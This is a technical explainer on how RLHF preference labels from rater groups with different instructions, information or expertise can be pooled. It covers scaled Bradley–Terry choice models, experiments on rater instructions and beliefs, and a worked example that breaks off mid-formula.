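# Pooling pairwise human preference labels from raters given different instructions

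## Preference labels, choice models and the scale parameter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. A person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two responses to it and says which response is better. The record of one such comparison is a preference label. Developers gather thousands of these labels and fit a reward model to them, a neural network that gives each response a number called its reward. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher rewards.

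The labels in one dataset often come from raters who worked under different conditions. Some had longer instructions, some could look facts up, and some were specialists. Raters who had the same instructions and the same information form an instruction group. Pooling means estimating one common reward from the labels of several groups. How well pooling works depends partly on the scale, a number that measures how deterministically a group's choices follow the reward. Most training code omits the scale.

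### One comparison and its record

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. In RLHF notation, this comparison is a triple (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w is the winning response and y_l is the losing one.

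The triple doesn't record why the rater preferred one response. The rater may have known that Zuma was out of office, looked it up, or just liked the longer and more careful answer. The triple usually omits the strength of the preference too. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an early eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and notes that developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training. He also points out that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the other one.

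### How several instruction groups end up in one dataset

Instructions can differ partly because they change over time. Companies usually buy preference labels from vendors, and Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions at the start, but they use the first weeks to calibrate, narrowing both the goals and the methodology, and expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches. Labels from the first and fifth weeks of the same project may therefore follow different guidance.

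Raters are also allowed different tools. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, encouraged their raters to search the internet but barred them from using language models. The raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) could use both search engines and leading language models, under strict guidelines. Pooling the two datasets therefore mixes labels from raters who had different ways to check a doubtful claim.

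Raters can also differ in expertise. The dataset of Wang and colleagues has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Just under half of the comparisons use general prompts. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science subset, work experience in software engineering for the code subset, and fluency in the language for the multilingual subset. The instructions also varied. Code raters had to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established coding style, and multilingual raters had to penalise answers in the wrong language. Even this single release therefore contains several instruction groups.

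Experiments can measure how far such differences change the labels. To describe the change, though, one needs a model of how a rater chooses.

### From random noise to a choice probability

Suppose responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B. The rater perceives these with some error, as r_A + ε_A and r_B + ε_B, and picks the response with the larger perceived reward. Economists call this a random utility model. The usual assumption is that the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with spread b, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below t is exp(−e^(−t/b)).

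Write Δ for the reward gap r_A − r_B. The rater picks A whenever ε_B is smaller than ε_A + Δ. If ε_A happens to equal t, the probability of this is exp(−e^(−(t+Δ)/b)). Averaging over all values of t, and substituting v = e^(−t/b), gives

P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−v) · exp(−v·e^(−Δ/b)) dv = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/b)).

The result is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), evaluated at Δ/b. With λ = 1/b it reads

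P(A over B) = σ(λ(r_A − r_B)).

The factor λ is the scale, the inverse of the noise spread. At λ = 1 the formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from match results. For a reward gap of 1, the scale has the following effect.

| Scale λ | Noise spread 1/λ | Probability of choosing the better response | Probability that two raters of the group agree |
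|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 62% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99.3% | 99% |

Labels from a group with a low scale are still useful. The scale multiplies the reward gap, so at λ = 0.5 raters still choose the better response 88% of the time when the gap is 4. The scaled model thus assumes that mistakes concentrate on close comparisons, but other models make different assumptions. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers both the scaled model and one in which a rater reports the label that fits the rewards with a fixed probability q and the opposite label otherwise. In that model, a careless rater errs at a rate of at least 1 − q even when one response is plainly terrible. The same paper also lets the scale go below zero, which describes a rater who systematically picks the worse response.

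Models of preference labels differ on where the noise comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, treat each rater as deterministic but personally biased, so the randomness comes from which rater receives the comparison. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Dong, Yu and Poupart instead give each rater a private utility for each response and add Gumbel noise to each choice. A low scale can therefore mean that individual raters are inconsistent or that consistent raters disagree with one another. If each comparison gets one label from a freshly drawn rater, both accounts predict the same label frequencies, and only repeated judgements by the same rater could distinguish them.

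If the noise is Gaussian instead of Gumbel, the cumulative normal distribution replaces the logistic function, giving the Thurstone model of 1927. The inverse of the noise spread plays the same role in this model as in Bradley–Terry. Sun and colleagues attribute the popularity of the Bradley–Terry form to its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

### Only the product of scale and reward is identifiable

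λ cannot be estimated from the labels of a single group. The choice probability depends on λ(r_A − r_B), so doubling every reward and halving λ leaves every prediction unchanged. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt also leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on reward differences. Researchers therefore fix λ at 1, often without comment. Dong and colleagues include the noise parameter but set it to 1 for simplicity. Sun and colleagues note that the rewards can absorb it. The standard training loss in Lambert's textbook, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), omits it.

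The same ambiguity arises wherever people infer rewards from noisy choices. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) finds that players' moves determine only the ratio of reward to noise, and that a wrong assumption about the noise biases the size of all the recovered rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a version of this result for Gaussian noise whose spread may differ between responses.

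The scale can be separated from the reward in two ways. The first is to adopt a convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of several components, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If the labels yield the coefficients 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the scale is 4. This works provided that the comparisons vary in every component, but the 4 is meaningful only in the convention's units. The second is to collect data other than comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds, for each response, the probability that its utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. This gives two equations for two unknowns, the mean reward and the spread.

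For a single group, none of this does much harm to the estimated ranking, because rescaling the reward doesn't change the order of the responses. With two groups, setting λ to 1 for both assumes that they are equally noisy. Suppose crowdworkers choose the better of two responses 62% of the time and experts choose it 88% of the time. A reward gap of 1 with scales of 0.5 and 2 fits these figures, and so does a gap of 4 with scales of 0.125 and 0.5. In both cases, the experts' scale is 4 times the crowdworkers' scale. One group's scale divided by that of a reference group is called the relative scale, and it can be estimated from the labels if both groups respond to the same underlying reward and judge overlapping or comparable responses.

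Without such overlap, a difference in λ again cannot be distinguished from a difference in Δ, as the data of Wang and colleagues illustrate. Their general, science and code raters, all from the vendor Scale AI, mostly called one response plainly "better". Ratings from the multilingual raters, who came from the vendor Translated, clustered around the middle of the seven-point range. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less in quality. The first explanation resembles a difference in λ, and the second is a difference in Δ. Because the two vendors' raters worked on different prompts, the distribution of ratings does not show which explanation is correct.

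### Other names for the scale

Several fields arrived at this parameter separately, and their names for it obscure the fact that they mean the same thing.

| Field | Name | Relation to λ |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | scale parameter | λ |
| Psychometrics | discrimination | λ |
| Reinforcement learning | rationality coefficient, inverse temperature | λ |
| Game theory | temperature, a measure of bounded rationality | 1/λ |
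| Crowdsourcing | trust, expertise | λ, sometimes with negative values allowed |

In test theory, a question's discrimination is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with a student's ability. When psychometric models describe raters, the rater replaces the question and the reward gap replaces ability.

The symbols are even more confusing than the names. Many authors write β for the rationality coefficient, but *The Missing Coefficients* uses β for the reward weights divided by the temperature. In much work on language models, β is the KL coefficient, which weights the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during training and is unrelated to how raters choose. Liu and colleagues write τ for the KL coefficient, while Dong and colleagues use τ for the noise spread.

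### Three ways in which groups can differ

Scale is only one thing that may separate two groups. They may also value different things, or one of them may lean towards a feature that should not count, such as the position of a response on the screen or its length. For a group g with both a scale and a bias, the choice model becomes

P_g(A over B) = σ(λ_g(r_A − r_B) + γ_g(z_A − z_B)),

where z is the irrelevant feature and γ_g is the strength of the group's leaning. A preference difference needs a more drastic change: the group gets rewards of its own, which no rescaling of the common reward can reproduce.

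The table gives the probability of choosing A in three comparisons with reward gaps of 2, 1 and −0.5. The second group has half the scale of the reference group. The third group places the opposite value on whatever distinguishes the responses in the second comparison. For the fourth group, the argument of σ is 1 higher when A is longer and 1 lower when B is longer.

| Comparison | Reference group | Half the scale | Different values | Bias towards length |
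|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 2, B longer | 88% | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Gap 1, A longer | 73% | 62% | 27% | 88% |
| Gap −0.5, A longer | 38% | 44% | 38% | 62% |

The noisy group and the length-biased group look identical on the first comparison but differ on the others. A lower scale pulls every probability towards 50% but never across it. Bias can push a probability across 50% when the reward gap is small, and the shift varies with the feature, here length. Different values can reverse the majority on any comparison, but a group's values can also differ without reversing any, if it finds one gap larger relative to another than the reference group does.

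Position bias is the easiest to check, because one can swap the order of the responses. Wang and colleagues instead looked at the average rating on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). It was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95, so any general leaning towards one position was slight. Length bias is harder to check, because length is part of the response and often correlates with its quality. Instructions can also make length affect the labels. Wang and colleagues' guidelines told raters who considered two responses tied to prefer the shorter one slightly. Whether that counts as bias or as preference depends on what the reward is supposed to measure.

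For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify raters' written reasons. Stylistic factors appeared in 5.9% of them and agreement with the user in 1.4%. The paper credits these low rates to its instruction to focus on substance. They are weak evidence about bias, because a rater can favour an answer for its formatting without noticing and still write about its correctness.

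Treating differences in preference as noise can make a reward model worse. *PrefMoE* (2026) compares several reward models as the pool grows from 10 raters to 100 and their judgements diverge. A filter designed for corrupted labels gave limited protection because the labels were not corrupt. A model with a single shared encoder deteriorated most, while one that routes labels to several specialised sub-networks hardly changed. With 10 fairly similar raters, the routed model had no real advantage over the single encoder.

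### The ordinary pooled likelihood

Standard practice allows for none of these differences. Given n labels from any number of groups, developers choose the reward function that maximises

ℓ(r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, y_w,ᵢ) − r(xᵢ, y_l,ᵢ)), for i = 1, …, n.

Liu and colleagues give this expression, divided by n, as the usual estimator, and Lambert's loss is its negative. The index i runs over labels. The formula has no term for the rater or the rater's instructions, so a label from an expert with a search engine enters it in the same form as one from a hurried crowdworker, with the scale at 1 for both.

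Filtering the ratings discards some of the information even earlier. Wang and colleagues obtained three to five ratings for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, dropped the comparison if even those lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average to a whole number. The remaining ratings agree closely, with a weighted Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.89, which they attribute partly to the filtering. Such filtering is sensible for training a reward model, but it removes some of the disagreement one would use to estimate a scale, making raters look more deterministic than they were.

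According to Dong and colleagues, the pooled likelihood targets the average of the raters' choice probabilities, which a single reward may not be able to reproduce. In one of their examples, the pooled labels favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one. Three equally large groups with nearly deterministic choices would produce this pattern if they ranked the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Under any single reward, the log-odds around such a loop must sum to zero, but here they sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08. Groups that differ only in scale cannot create such a loop if their scales are positive, because they all favour the same response in every pair, and so does their average.

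## How instructions and information change the labels

In existing datasets, groups of raters with different instructions usually also differ in their prompts or vendors, so any of these differences could explain a gap between their labels. If researchers instead randomly assign different instructions to raters from one pool and have them judge the same comparisons, a gap larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the instructions.

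*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of such experiments with a simple driving game. Every participant learned the same scoring rules. The groups differed only in what they saw, what they had practised or which question they answered when comparing two routes.

### One set of scoring rules, two ways to compare routes

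In the game, a vehicle moves across a grid. In the version Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use as their example, each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game. The rater sees two short stretches of driving, called segments, and says which is better. Both segments start from the same square and contain the same number of moves.

A rater can decide which of two segments is better in at least two sensible ways. A segment's partial return is the sum of the points earned in it. Its regret is the number of points its moves gave up compared with the best possible play. These two measures can rank segments differently. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, so the best possible score is 40. Segment A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, while segment B goes three moves towards the goal.

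| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best possible score from the final square | 50 − 13 = 37 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Regret | 40 − (−2 + 37) = 5 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |

With a scale of 1, a rater who judges by partial return chooses A with probability σ(1), or 73%. A rater who accepts the same scoring rules but judges by regret chooses A with probability σ(−5), or 0.7%.

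Formally, the regret of one move is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V* is the best score obtainable from the current square and Q* is the best score obtainable after making that move. If every move has a certain outcome, Q* equals the points for the move plus V* of the next square. When one adds up the moves of a segment, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves V*(start) minus the partial return minus V*(end). For two segments with the same start, the regret model is therefore

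P(A over B) = σ((R_A − R_B) + (V_A − V_B)),

where R is the partial return and V is the best possible score from the final square. The partial return model lacks the second bracket. This has the same form as the bias term γ(z_A − z_B) in the general choice model, with the value of the final square as the feature z, and like length it may count as a bias or as a preference. Either way, rescaling cannot turn one model into the other, so a common reward for each segment with a separate scale for each group won't fit both kinds of rater.

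Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider a third quantity, the change in expected return, which is the points earned plus the value of the final square minus the value of the first. When each move has only one possible outcome, this is regret with the sign reversed. When outcomes depend on chance, the two can produce different rankings. For example, buying a lottery ticket is an equally poor decision whether it wins or loses, so regret is the same in both cases, but the change in expected return is higher for the winner.

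### Showing the numbers, training the raters, changing the question

The first intervention gave raters information that real projects don't have. One group saw each segment's partial return beside it, another saw each segment's regret, and a control group saw only the routes. Nobody told the raters to use the numbers. Each rater labelled 35 to 50 pairs.

For the second intervention, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught raters to calculate one of the two quantities, let them practise with feedback, and then asked for 50 labels with a question worded to match that quantity. A follow-up experiment used the same lessons but collected the labels in a different game, which had a spaceship, different scoring rules and a different appearance.

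The third intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage preferences based on partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage preferences based on regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They repeated the experiment in a version of the driving game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit. In that version, they replaced the partial return question with "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage preferences based on the change in expected return.

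They measured how well the intended model predicted the labels, compared with how well it predicted the control group's labels. They also measured the quality of the reward learned from the labels. To do this, they fitted a reward under the intended model, computed the best way to play under that reward, and checked how often that way of playing was close to optimal under the true scoring rules.

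| Intervention | Intended model | Raters (intervention / control) | Fit of the labels | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | better, p < 0.01 | better |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | better, p < 0.01 | better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | better, p < 0.01 | worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | better, p < 0.01 | better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | better, p < 0.01 | better |
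| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | no difference | better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | slightly better, p < 0.05 | better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | slightly better, not significant | better |
| Question, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | slightly better, not significant | better |
| Question, game with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | unclear, not significant | mixed |

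Showing raters the numbers and training them both had clear effects in the original game, but the effect of regret training did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because the regret-trained raters had to learn a laborious calculation and then a new set of rules, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. Regret training also had less room to improve the labels, since raters in the control group already followed regret more closely than the trained raters followed partial return. People seem to judge routes by the quality of the decisions unless told otherwise.

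Changing the question took almost no effort, but the effects were small and sometimes unintended. In the game with tunnels, asking raters which path they would prefer to start with significantly moved their labels towards regret, though it wasn't meant to. The question about decision-making was meant to have that effect, but its effect wasn't significant. Developers therefore can't assume that raters will interpret a reworded guideline as intended.

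Labels that fit the intended model better don't always produce a better learned reward. Training in partial return brought the labels closer to the partial return model but made the learned reward worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of identifying a reward under that model. They state in their conclusion that all the training interventions improved the learned reward, which this result contradicts. Regret training in the spaceship game improved the learned reward without improving the labels' fit. The researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test. Their tests of fit compare individual labels, but each group had nine or ten people who each supplied dozens of labels, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

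The interventions could have improved the fit by changing either the quantity that raters followed or their scale, λ. Before measuring the fit, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues multiplied the rewards by whichever constant made the labels most probable, and this constant is λ. A group that followed the same quantity with less noise would therefore also have shown a better fit. The researchers also counted how often raters chose the option with the better value of the intended quantity. This measure does not assume any particular noise, but it also rises when noise falls. Displaying the partial return could easily both change the quantity that raters follow and reduce their noise, because it draws attention to the number and saves raters from estimating it.

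The pairs on which partial return and regret disagree would be the most informative. A lower scale cannot reverse a majority, so if most of the control group chose the better decision and most of the trained group chose the higher score, the quantity raters used to compare the pairs must have changed. Such a change is likely, at least for training, because raters practised a specific calculation. For pooling, it would count as a preference difference or a bias, even though the researchers held the underlying scoring rules fixed.

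### What raters believe the AI can do

The regret model assumes that the system acts optimally after each segment, but raters may not expect it to. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. Two raters who agree on the value of time and how bad a crash would be can still choose different roads if they disagree about how reliably the car drives.

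Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the best possible play in the regret model with the play that the rater expects. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one leads to a decision at which the AI will either win or lose a point. If the rater believes that the AI will choose wrongly with probability p, they expect the risky action to earn 1 − 2p points on average. At a scale of 1, the rater prefers the risky action with probability 69% if p is 0.1 but only 35% if p is 0.8, so a change in belief can reverse the likely preference. Because the scale is a separate parameter, the model can represent a rater who is completely consistent but has entirely wrong beliefs about the AI.

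To find out whether beliefs affect real labels, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos from a driving simulator and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of videos. Each pair showed two legal drives, a faster one that left little room for error and a slower, more cautious one.

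The people who had seen the crash favored the cautious drives more than those who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This is the probability that a random person from the crash group gave more cautious answers than a random person from the safe-video group, minus the probability of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment shows that two opposite impressions of the car led to different labels, but not that either impression changes labels compared with giving no information.

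Dandekar and colleagues excluded much of their data. Only 146 participants passed the attention checks, and they randomly dropped eight of those to leave 46 in each group. They then used only the answers in which people reported extreme confidence. They defend this as quality control, because unconfident answers on online platforms often come from people who are rushing. But the videos may have affected people's confidence, in which case the remaining answers no longer provide a randomized comparison.

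The result fits a change in beliefs, and the participants' comments support this reading. When asked which skills the car should learn, people who had seen the crash wrote comments that GPT-4 scored as more worried about its safety. Two other explanations remain. A crash video may make people more afraid of accidents in general, which would change what they value. A change in scale could also have contributed, because the analysis averages each person's answers. If most people already favoured caution, a group that chose less randomly would favour it more often.

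If the groups' labels differ because their beliefs differ, averaging the groups is a poor solution, because one belief is closer to the truth than the other. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the effect of wrong beliefs with simulated raters and an agent on a grid with cliffs. The agent made a random move with a fixed probability, and the raters assumed a probability that could be wrong. When the agent never moved at random, raters who knew this produced an agent with an average score of 7.92, while raters who assumed 30% random moves produced one with 1.71. When half the moves were random, the correct assumption led to a score of −7.36, and assuming no random moves led to −8.45. But the correct belief was not always best. When 10% of the moves were random, assuming none led to a score of 3.11, while the correct assumption led to 1.47.

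Dandekar and colleagues also prove a bound for a simplified case with noiseless labels, a small table of states and a policy that obeys every label. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight that each step gives to the next. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 leads to a loss of at most 10. The practical advice is to show raters representative examples of what the current system does before they label. Choosing examples that hide its failures would also change the labels, but Dandekar and colleagues regard that as manipulation.

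### Raters who know the purpose, and raters who interpret the rules

Raters may also know what their labels are for. In studies from 2024 and 2025, summarised by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Treiman and colleagues found that people often change their answers when they believe the answers will shape a learning system. Sometimes they override their own judgement to teach the system a norm they think it should have. Their label then means "the AI should do this" rather than "I like this better". A rater can pursue either aim very consistently, so the resulting gap is a preference difference, which a scale parameter would not correct. In the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues, all participants, including the control group, read that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, so the experiment doesn't show how much this knowledge mattered.

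Raters given the same instructions may also label the same comparison differently. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Buyl and colleagues (2025) found that annotators have wide discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and that their judgements often vary. If half of a group puts helpfulness first when the principles conflict and the other half puts harmlessness first, the group's scale on those comparisons will be low even though each rater is consistent. A more specific guideline could raise the scale simply by settling which principle takes priority.

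Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and Dandekar and colleagues assigned people at random, but those people judged vehicle movements in a driving game and a driving simulator, not language-model responses under different written guidelines. Their results therefore don't show how large such effects are for chatbots. Partial return and regret also coincide in most language-model training, because raters judge a single response instead of a sequence of decisions. The distinction could matter for long conversations and for agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

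### Labels as survey answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from this work that preference labels are closer to survey measurements than to observations of a fixed preference. A survey's question wording, option order and stated purpose all affect its answers, and survey researchers treat these effects as part of what they must measure.

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) extend this argument. Drawing on sixty years of research on opinions, they argue that one should check whether a label expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost uncorrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. He concluded that they had no opinion and answered anyway. Later experiments showed that people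 may choose option A over option B yet rate B higher when they score the two separately, and that they respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate.

Their categories correspond fairly well to the terms of the choice model, although one of them can correspond to either noise or bias.

| Source of the label | Example | How to detect it | Counterpart in the choice model |
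|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | One person rates the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 | Ask again later | Scale near zero on that item |
| Opinion formed on the spot | One person rates the same neutral answer about Kanye West at 87 and 54 | Reword the item | Noise, or bias if a wording pushes everyone the same way |
| Mistake in the task | One person rates a reply that merely repeats the prompt at 91 and 50 | Include items with an obvious answer | Fixed rate of errors |
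| Different reading of the criterion | "Helpful" means informative to one person and comforting to another | Compare groups item by item | Preference difference |

Asking a rater the same question again does not reveal that they interpret a word differently from other raters, because a person who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will answer consistently. Different causes of disagreement also need different remedies. Someone who doesn't know the cause might build a separate reward for each rater when a clearer definition of "helpful" would have been enough.

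### Ratings that change with repetition or rewording

The numerical ratings in the table come from PRISM, while the two readings of "helpful" are hypothetical. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a scale of 1 to 100. They found 44 such cases, with an average gap of 35 points. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to mistakes and 1 to a real but unsettled view.

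The 57% figure covers only the 44 cases, all with inconsistent scores, so it is not the share of all preference labels that express no opinion. It also depends partly on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content, which is why all 18 cases with greetings and similar exchanges were classified as "no opinion". The rate of inconsistency is also uncertain. It is 20% among similar pairs in PRISM in the main text, but 55% in an appendix that counts many more pairs.

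To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about harm. In it, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Li and colleagues gave the raters one example for each end of the scale and told them to place everything else according to their own values, so part of the disagreement results from the instructions. In separate analyses, features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in the ratings, and the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%.

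Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in this dataset that they considered equivalent except in wording. In 16.7% of the paired ratings, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. The results for each pair are more informative than this overall figure because they help separate noise from bias.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average rating of each | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
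|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Unsafe operation of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, many people changed their rating a good deal, but the changes cancelled out, as noise would, and the average hardly moved. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, so the second wording made people more lenient as a group. This would indicate a bias if the two prompts were equivalent, but they may not be. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged which pairs were equivalent. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, either, so it is unclear how much the ratings would have varied without any change in wording.

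Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a very small survey of 15 people, using two pairs of harm prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the two pairs (p = 0.025). About 13% of the participants (two people) changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the other thirteen people all moved by less than 15 points, those two must have moved across much of the scale to produce such an average. The survey suggests that wording can matter but gives no useful estimate of how much.

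### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Developers often respond to unreliable labels by dropping the people who produced them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. Their appendix gives a lower figure of 11.3%. There they repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 prompts and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half, which corresponds to removing inconsistent raters, changed 17 verdicts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). Only the sum of the two shares is close to 18.6%, and the paper does not explain that figure.

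This share depends on the choice of prompts. Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline cases, and 64% of the prompts come from the middle of the range of harm they aimed for. A small change in the pool of raters can reverse a close vote, so a dataset with more clear-cut prompts would probably show fewer reversals.

A more serious problem is how Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent. But the prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who distinguishes mild from severe cases will show more variation than someone who rates the whole theme at 100.

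This may explain part of their most striking result. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and the inconsistency ratio correlated with the average rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise, because inconsistent raters are also more permissive. Alternatively, strict raters may only appear consistent because their ratings cluster at the top of the scale. In that case, removing the "inconsistent" half would remove people with more lenient or more finely graded standards, which would change the values in the dataset while appearing to reduce its noise. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so checking the traits of the remaining raters would not easily reveal such a change. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

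These findings also concern ratings of single items, and not all of them carry over to pairwise labels. If one person rates everything 13 points higher than another, the two will disagree about which prompts exceed a threshold of 50. But they will agree about which of two prompts is more harmful, because the constant difference cancels in the comparison. Differences in strictness can therefore reverse verdicts in PluriHarms without affecting preference labels. Changes in wording that shift one item's rating relative to another's, as with the reactor prompts, would still affect preference labels.

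## Pooling with one scale and with a scale for each group

When two groups of raters value the same things but one chooses more carefully, the ordinary pooled likelihood, which uses one scale for both groups, may rank two responses in the wrong order. This can happen even though neither group favours the worse response in any comparison. Giving each group its own scale corrects the error, provided that the groups' comparisons overlap.

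### A wrong ranking from two sound groups

Suppose three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A careful group of raters chooses with a scale of 2 and a hasty group with a scale of 0.5. The two groups label A against B equally often, but only the hasty group labels A against C, and nobody labels B against C. As the number of labels grows, the shares approach the following values.

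| Comparison | Careful group | Hasty group | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B: share choosing B | 88.1% | 62.2% | 75.2% |
| A or C: share choosing C | no labels | 73.1% | 73.1% |

If every label has a scale of 1, the estimated reward gap is the log-odds of the share in the last column. This gives log(0.752/0.248) = 1.11 for B and log(0.731/0.269) = 1.00 for C, so B appears better than C. The ordinary likelihood treats the hasty group's mistakes as evidence that C is only slightly better than A. This lowers B's estimate less, because half of B's labels come from people who seldom make mistakes.

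Collecting more labels makes the wrong order more likely. With 100 labels for each of the two pairs, about 63% of datasets would give the wrong order. That share would rise to 86% with 1,000 labels per pair and to more than 99.9% with 10,000.

The error arises because the groups labelled different pairs. If both groups had labelled both pairs equally often, the one-scale estimates would be 1.11 for B and 1.79 for C. The order would be right, but C would appear 1.6 times as far from A as B is, when the true ratio is 2. Preference datasets often lack this even mix, because specialists get the specialist prompts and later batches follow newer instructions.

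Fixing the careful group's scale at 1 and letting the hasty group's scale vary repairs the estimate. The careful group's log-odds on A and B are 2, so B gets a reward of 2. The hasty group's log-odds on the same pair are 0.5, so its scale is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Its log-odds on A and C are 1, so C gets a reward of 1/0.25 = 4.

| | True value | One scale | A scale for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
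| Reward of B | 1 | 1.11 | 2 |
| Reward of C | 2 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Hasty group's relative scale | 0.25 | 1 (assumed) | 0.25 |

The repaired rewards have the correct order and proportions, but they are twice the true rewards because they are now measured in units of the careful group's noise.

### The joint likelihood

With more responses and more groups, one can't solve for the rewards pair by pair, but the same idea works as a likelihood. A rater from group g chooses response i over response j with probability

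p_ijg = σ(λ_g(r_i − r_j)).

Let n_ijg be the number of times group g compared i with j, and ȳ_ijg the share of those labels that favoured i. The joint log-likelihood is

ℓ(r, λ) = Σ n_ijg [ȳ_ijg log p_ijg + (1 − ȳ_ijg) log(1 − p_ijg)],

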